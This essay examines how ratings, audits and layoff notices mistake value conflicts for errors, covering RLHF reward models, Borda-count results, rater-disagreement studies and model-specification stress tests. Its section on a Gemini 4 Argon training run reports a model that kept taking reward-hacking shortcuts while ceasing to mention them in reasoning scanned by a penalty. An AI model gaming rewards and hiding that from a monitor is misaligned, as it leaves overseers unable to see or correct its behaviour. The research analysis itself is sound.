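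The audit worked, in that officials learned the model was failing and stopped it. But it did not address the objection that many residents had. The city had consulted its Participation Council, which advises on welfare and includes people who receive it. Before the pilot, members had objected to the whole idea of using a model to look for suspects among people asking for help. Eliminating wrongful flags would not have answered that objection, because Smart Check would still have treated every applicant as a possible cheat.

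Here the officials concentrated on the machine, while the residents spoke about its objective. Measuring bias turned a dispute about trust into a problem that engineers could work on. If the pilot had gone well, the city could have pointed to a clean audit and launched the model without answering the council. A better audit would have recorded the objection to the model's objective separately and named an official who had to reply to it.

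The city had reasons for its objective too. It has to guard public money somehow, and after it abandoned the model, caseworkers decided whom to investigate. Caseworkers can also be biased, and their reasons are harder to test than a model with 15 inputs.

### Layoffs that employers put down to AI

Some records rely on the word of the organisation that made the decision, without an examiner. In March 2025 New York State added a box to the notice that large employers must file before mass layoffs. Employers tick it if "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the job losses, and then name the technology, such as AI. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of the employers that had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had yet ticked the box.

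The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks the reasons American employers give when they announce job cuts, attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI in 2025, between 4% and 5% of the total. Yet when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed businesses in its region that August, only about 1% of service firms reported laying off workers because of AI in the previous six months.

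These sources cover different places and periods, and a small share of firms can account for many jobs, so the figures don't strictly contradict one another. But employers also have reasons to explain job cuts differently to different audiences. Investors may welcome hearing that a company needs fewer people because it uses AI, and some will prefer that to hearing that it hired too many. Employers gain nothing by giving a state labour department the same explanation, and ticking the box could attract attention from journalists and legislators. Statements to investors could therefore exaggerate AI's role while state filings leave it out.

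Even an honest employer may find it hard to say whether AI caused its job cuts. When Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, a senior executive told staff that AI was a transformative technology and that the company needed to be leaner. Two days later, Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now", and attributed them to culture. A company might also cut staff to pay for data centres, or because it expects AI to do their work next year, though in neither case has AI already taken over anyone's job.

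Even if AI has produced savings, managers still chose what to do with them. They could have kept the staff and produced more, retrained them, or reduced the workforce slowly as people left. Competition may have limited their options, but a notice that gives AI as the reason records none of this. It puts a choice between the interests of owners, customers and workers in the same category as a broken machine.

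A labour department could get better evidence by asking employers which tasks an AI system had taken over and who had done them before. It could return to a sample of those employers six months later. If an employer had hired contractors to do the same work, AI was a poor explanation for the layoffs. If the system was doing the work and output had held up, the explanation was probably true, and the dismissed workers could argue with the managers about how to share the gains.

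## Ratings used to train language models: when disagreement is recorded as error

A labour department can phone an employer to ask what a ticked box meant, but developers of language models collect far more ratings and usually feed them to a program that receives each rater's choice without the reasons for it. If raters disagree because they want different things, the program may treat the disagreement as rater error and train the model to give the answers the larger group prefers.

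### From a rating to a changed model

Developers call the standard method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline, it has four steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

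Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Training fits the scores to the raters' choices. If 70% of raters choose A over B, A's score will be about 0.85 higher than B's, and the last step pushes the language model towards A for every user.

The formula assumes that all raters share one view of quality and sometimes make mistakes. But a 70–30 split can also arise when 30% of raters consistently prefer B. The reward model gets the same data in both cases.

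A request in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) shows how a value conflict can count against a model. The user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. A rater who thinks an assistant should do what its user asks will mark down an answer that contains warnings, while a rater who thinks it shouldn't help to mislead a board will mark down an answer without them. Whichever answer the model gives, one of them will record it as the worse one, just as a rater would if the model had made an arithmetic mistake.

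### An election that nobody called

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model ranks answers by Borda count when it lacks information that affected the raters' choices. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The missing information, which the researchers call hidden context, can include who the rater was or what instructions the rater had. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs of answers, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

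Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The company asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income Americans pay for college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. That helps the majority slightly but hurts poorer students a great deal.

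The invented figures below extend the example to three possible answers. Each student values each answer from 0 to 10 and, between two answers, always picks the one they value more.

| Answer | Value to well-off students (80%) | Value to poorer students (20%) | Average value | Borda count | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the grant | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 80% | +0.97 |
| Gives it one sentence | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 50% | 0 |
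| Explains it in full | 6 | 10 | 6.8 | 20% | −0.97 |

The answer with one sentence about the grant has the highest average value, and nobody much minds it. The sentence makes the answer worth one point less to each well-off student and nine points more to each poorer student. But the answer loses 80% of its comparisons with the one that doesn't mention the grant. Comparisons show which answer a student prefers but not by how much, so the reward model ranks this answer second and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

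A poorer student who later discovered the omission might well call the chatbot biased. An engineer looking for a bug would find that the reward model had fitted the ratings correctly. The people who could explain the outcome are those who decided to ask these customers, count every choice equally and ignore how strongly anyone felt.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no fixed procedure can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone, however many it has. But if raters' departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer, the learned ranking generally matches the average one. Treating disagreement as noise is therefore reasonable when raters make random, careless mistakes, but it can produce a badly wrong ranking when they are split over particular answers.

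The average isn't obviously the right standard either. It gives a lot of weight to people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

The Borda count also doesn't always follow the majority, a problem that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) emphasises. Suppose 55 raters like a blunt answer best, then a tactful one, then a vague one. Another 45 like the tactful answer best, then the vague one, then the blunt one. The blunt answer beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so its Borda count is 55%. The tactful answer scores 72.5% and wins, because everybody prefers it to the vague one. If the developers had left out the vague answer, the blunt one would have won.

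Raters can also gain by misreporting what they like. If the 55 all pretended to find the tactful answer worst, its score would fall to 45% and the blunt answer would win. Paid raters who see a few random pairs probably don't plan this carefully, but an organised group of users might.

Real training is more complicated than an election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites the objection that a language model can produce a vast range of related answers, not a short list of candidates, and that the model changes while developers are still collecting ratings. The theorem can't predict the outcome of any particular training run, so it is best taken as a warning about what the method tends to do.

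### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common real disagreement is in two collections of ratings. In MultiPref, four raters compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which every rater had only a slight preference or none.

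Before this study, developers who downloaded either collection could see only the raters' combined verdicts, so they could not tell which answers had divided people. The published version of HelpSteer2 also left out the examples with high disagreement.

The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded why the raters might have disagreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
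|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| A refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Most of these disagreements are not strictly value conflicts. People who like short answers lose nothing when somebody else gets a long one, and a model could adapt to each user or ask what they want. Disagreements over safety refusals come closer. In one MultiPref request, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and a model can't help with that while also refusing to condone hitting animals.

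Mistakes can be hard to spot, so a dissenting rater may be the only one who noticed a real fault. Disagreement between raters therefore doesn't prove that their values conflict. If developers keep only the majority's choice, they lose the dissenting rater's evidence and reward the model for the mistake.

Ordinary reward models scored one answer clearly higher than the other even when raters disagreed. One of them predicted scores on a five-point scale, and the average gap between its higher-scored answer and the other was 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 when they were strongly divided. Training on every rater's choice instead of the majority's did not solve the problem.

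The same mistake can occur in tests of finished models. Developers often ask one language model to judge another's answers, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that these judges consistently chose a winner even where people disagreed. A model could therefore lose points for refusing an unsafe request or asking what an unclear one meant, even though some raters would have preferred that. The researchers suggest identifying disputed examples and removing them from the test. This would make the test fairer, but the developer would still have to decide how the model should respond to such requests.

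### Reward models that keep the disagreement

A reward model can instead predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues built one version that gives each answer an average score and a spread. Developers can then rank answers by a cautious score, such as the level that 99% of the predicted scores exceed. For a bell-shaped range, that is

cautious score = average − 2.33 × spread

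Suppose one answer has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 1.0, and another has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. The first has the higher average but the lower cautious score, −1.33 compared with −0.20.

The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which instruction each rater had followed. The researchers then gave it pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into producing something harmful.

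| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both together | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Compared with the standard model, cautious scoring roughly halved the preference for harmful answers and reduced helpfulness only slightly. Without cautious scoring, the model that predicted a range did slightly worse than the standard one. The researchers tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

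The ranges may be more useful for diagnosis. In the version with an average and a spread, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings. When the researchers combined the two sets of ratings, the figure fell to 53%. Developers could take a drop like that as a sign that their raters were judging by different standards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built reward models of this kind, which distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones better than standard models did, by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

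Neither method determines what to do about the conflicts it finds. Cautious scoring comes close to giving the unhappiest raters a veto. This is sensible for instructions that could get somebody hurt, but on a political question it might favour an answer too bland to be informative, so someone still has to choose how cautious to be.

### When the rules contradict each other

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave, in documents called model specifications or constitutions, and often use language models to do the grading. This reduces reliance on raters' tastes, but a specification can also contain value conflicts.

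To find them, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues started with a list of more than 3,000 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and asked language models to write requests in which serving one value would mean compromising the other. They also wrote versions in which the user strongly favoured one of the two values. After filtering, they had more than 410,000 scenarios, including about 300,000 that were reasonably distinct.

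Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. At least two models diverged significantly in more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models did so in more than 70,000.

These figures don't show how often models disagree in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to be difficult. Models from different companies may also diverge because the companies want different things. A more telling test used five OpenAI models, all supposed to follow the same published specification. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with it. All five OpenAI models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where they behaved most alike and in 9.7% of those where they differed most.

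When five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules themselves may be at fault. In one example, the specification required models to assume that users had good intentions and also to avoid giving out risky information. A model asked a possibly legitimate research question broke the safety rule if it answered and the rule about intentions if it refused. A compliance record would list either response as the model's failure, although the people who wrote the rules had not said which should take priority.

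The graders often disagreed about what counted as a failure. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of 5,000 answers, OpenAI's o3 flagged 36%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 37%. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, but Claude and o3 would have agreed on about half by chance, given how often each flagged an answer. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

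One disagreement was over a home-school science curriculum that an OpenAI model wrote for parents who wanted evolution and climate change left out. The o3 grader accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, but Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues read such disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the specification, not from oversights. They recommend using these disagreements to find rules that need clearer wording.

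That advice is good but limited. Under it, a bad grade is a clue about where to look, much as a complaint would be for Killoran and Park. Clearer wording can settle what a rule means, but not whether parents should get the curriculum they asked for, and a very precise rule would only make one side win more consistently. All the graders and tested models have since been replaced, and newer ones may follow such documents better, but a more obedient model would still have trouble with two rules that require opposite things.

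### Punishment as a message

People who rate a model may also be trying to tell it something that a score can't convey. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), participants trained cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. They could reward the dogs with treats or praise, or punish them with a scolding or a mild shock.

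To get a dog to go into the house, most people would probably praise it for each correct step and scold it for each wrong one. This works if the dog understands praise to mean "that was right". But a dog that wants as much praise as possible can get more by walking towards the house, stepping back and walking forward again, collecting praise each time without ever going inside.

In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants gave at least one pattern of feedback that such a dog could exploit. The researchers examined a loop that went up the path, through the garden and back to the start. With a treat worth +1 and a shock −1, one lap earned the dog 1.2 on average, even after its punishments for trampling the flowers.

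In a later experiment, 180 participants trained simulated dogs that actually learned from their feedback. Some dogs treated the feedback as a signal of which actions were correct, and their trainers taught them the whole task. Dogs that treated it as a reward to maximise learned to stay on the path, but their trainers generally failed to get them into the house. The task was possible, since a simulated trainer that saved its rewards for the end could teach every kind of dog. The human trainers did not reduce the rewards that the dogs were exploiting, and gave slightly more of them to some of the dogs that exploited them best.

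The same thing happened when the learner was a simulated child. In a follow-up, *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. Under Malle and colleagues' Path Model, too, people who blame someone owe an explanation, which a rating cannot include.

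These results apply only partly to language models. A dog can exploit feedback by walking in circles because it receives feedback at every step. Comparing two finished answers creates no such loop, and Ho and colleagues note that the two theories of feedback make the same prediction for a single choice. The danger is greater for AI agents that receive rewards at many points during a long task. But even a single rating can fail to convey the rater's reason. If a rater marks down a refusal as a protest against the company's policy, the rating records only that this answer was worse than the other one. Training may then produce politer refusals, fewer refusals or longer answers, depending on what else the better-rated answers had in common.

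### A penalty on the wrong text

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended. By accident, the penalty applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The model could therefore reduce the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts, even if it kept taking them.

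Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which come from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words about hacking, the usual term for such shortcuts, became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

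If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. An overseer who searched the reasoning for talk of hacking would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. One small run is limited evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere, but Dragan and Popa cite it as a reason Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

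This was a technical accident rather than a case of displaced blame, since everyone agreed that shortcuts were bad. But it shows that a misdirected correction can do harm as well as fail, because the run made the behaviour harder to see, which would have made the next correction harder.

### Asking raters for a reason

None of these studies asked raters what they held responsible for a bad answer, so the idea that ratings contain displaced blame is an inference. A rater who marks down a refusal may think the model has malfunctioned, dislike the rule it followed or just find its tone preachy, and the reward model receives the same choice in each case.

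Developers could distinguish a lapse from a settled preference by showing some raters the same pair again a few weeks later. Suppose 30% of raters chose B the first time. If they had all slipped at random, only about 30% of them would choose B again, whereas nearly all of them would if they really preferred it. Developers would have to record which rater made which choice, but raters wouldn't have to explain their choices.

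Measuring blame would require a version of the missing experiment that compares faults with value conflicts. Researchers could plant a factual error in some answers and have others follow a published rule that many people dislike. Raters would choose between answers as usual, then say whether the one they rejected contained a mistake, followed a bad rule or was just one they liked less. How often raters called the rule-following answers mistakes would give developers a direct estimate of how much displaced blame their ratings contain.
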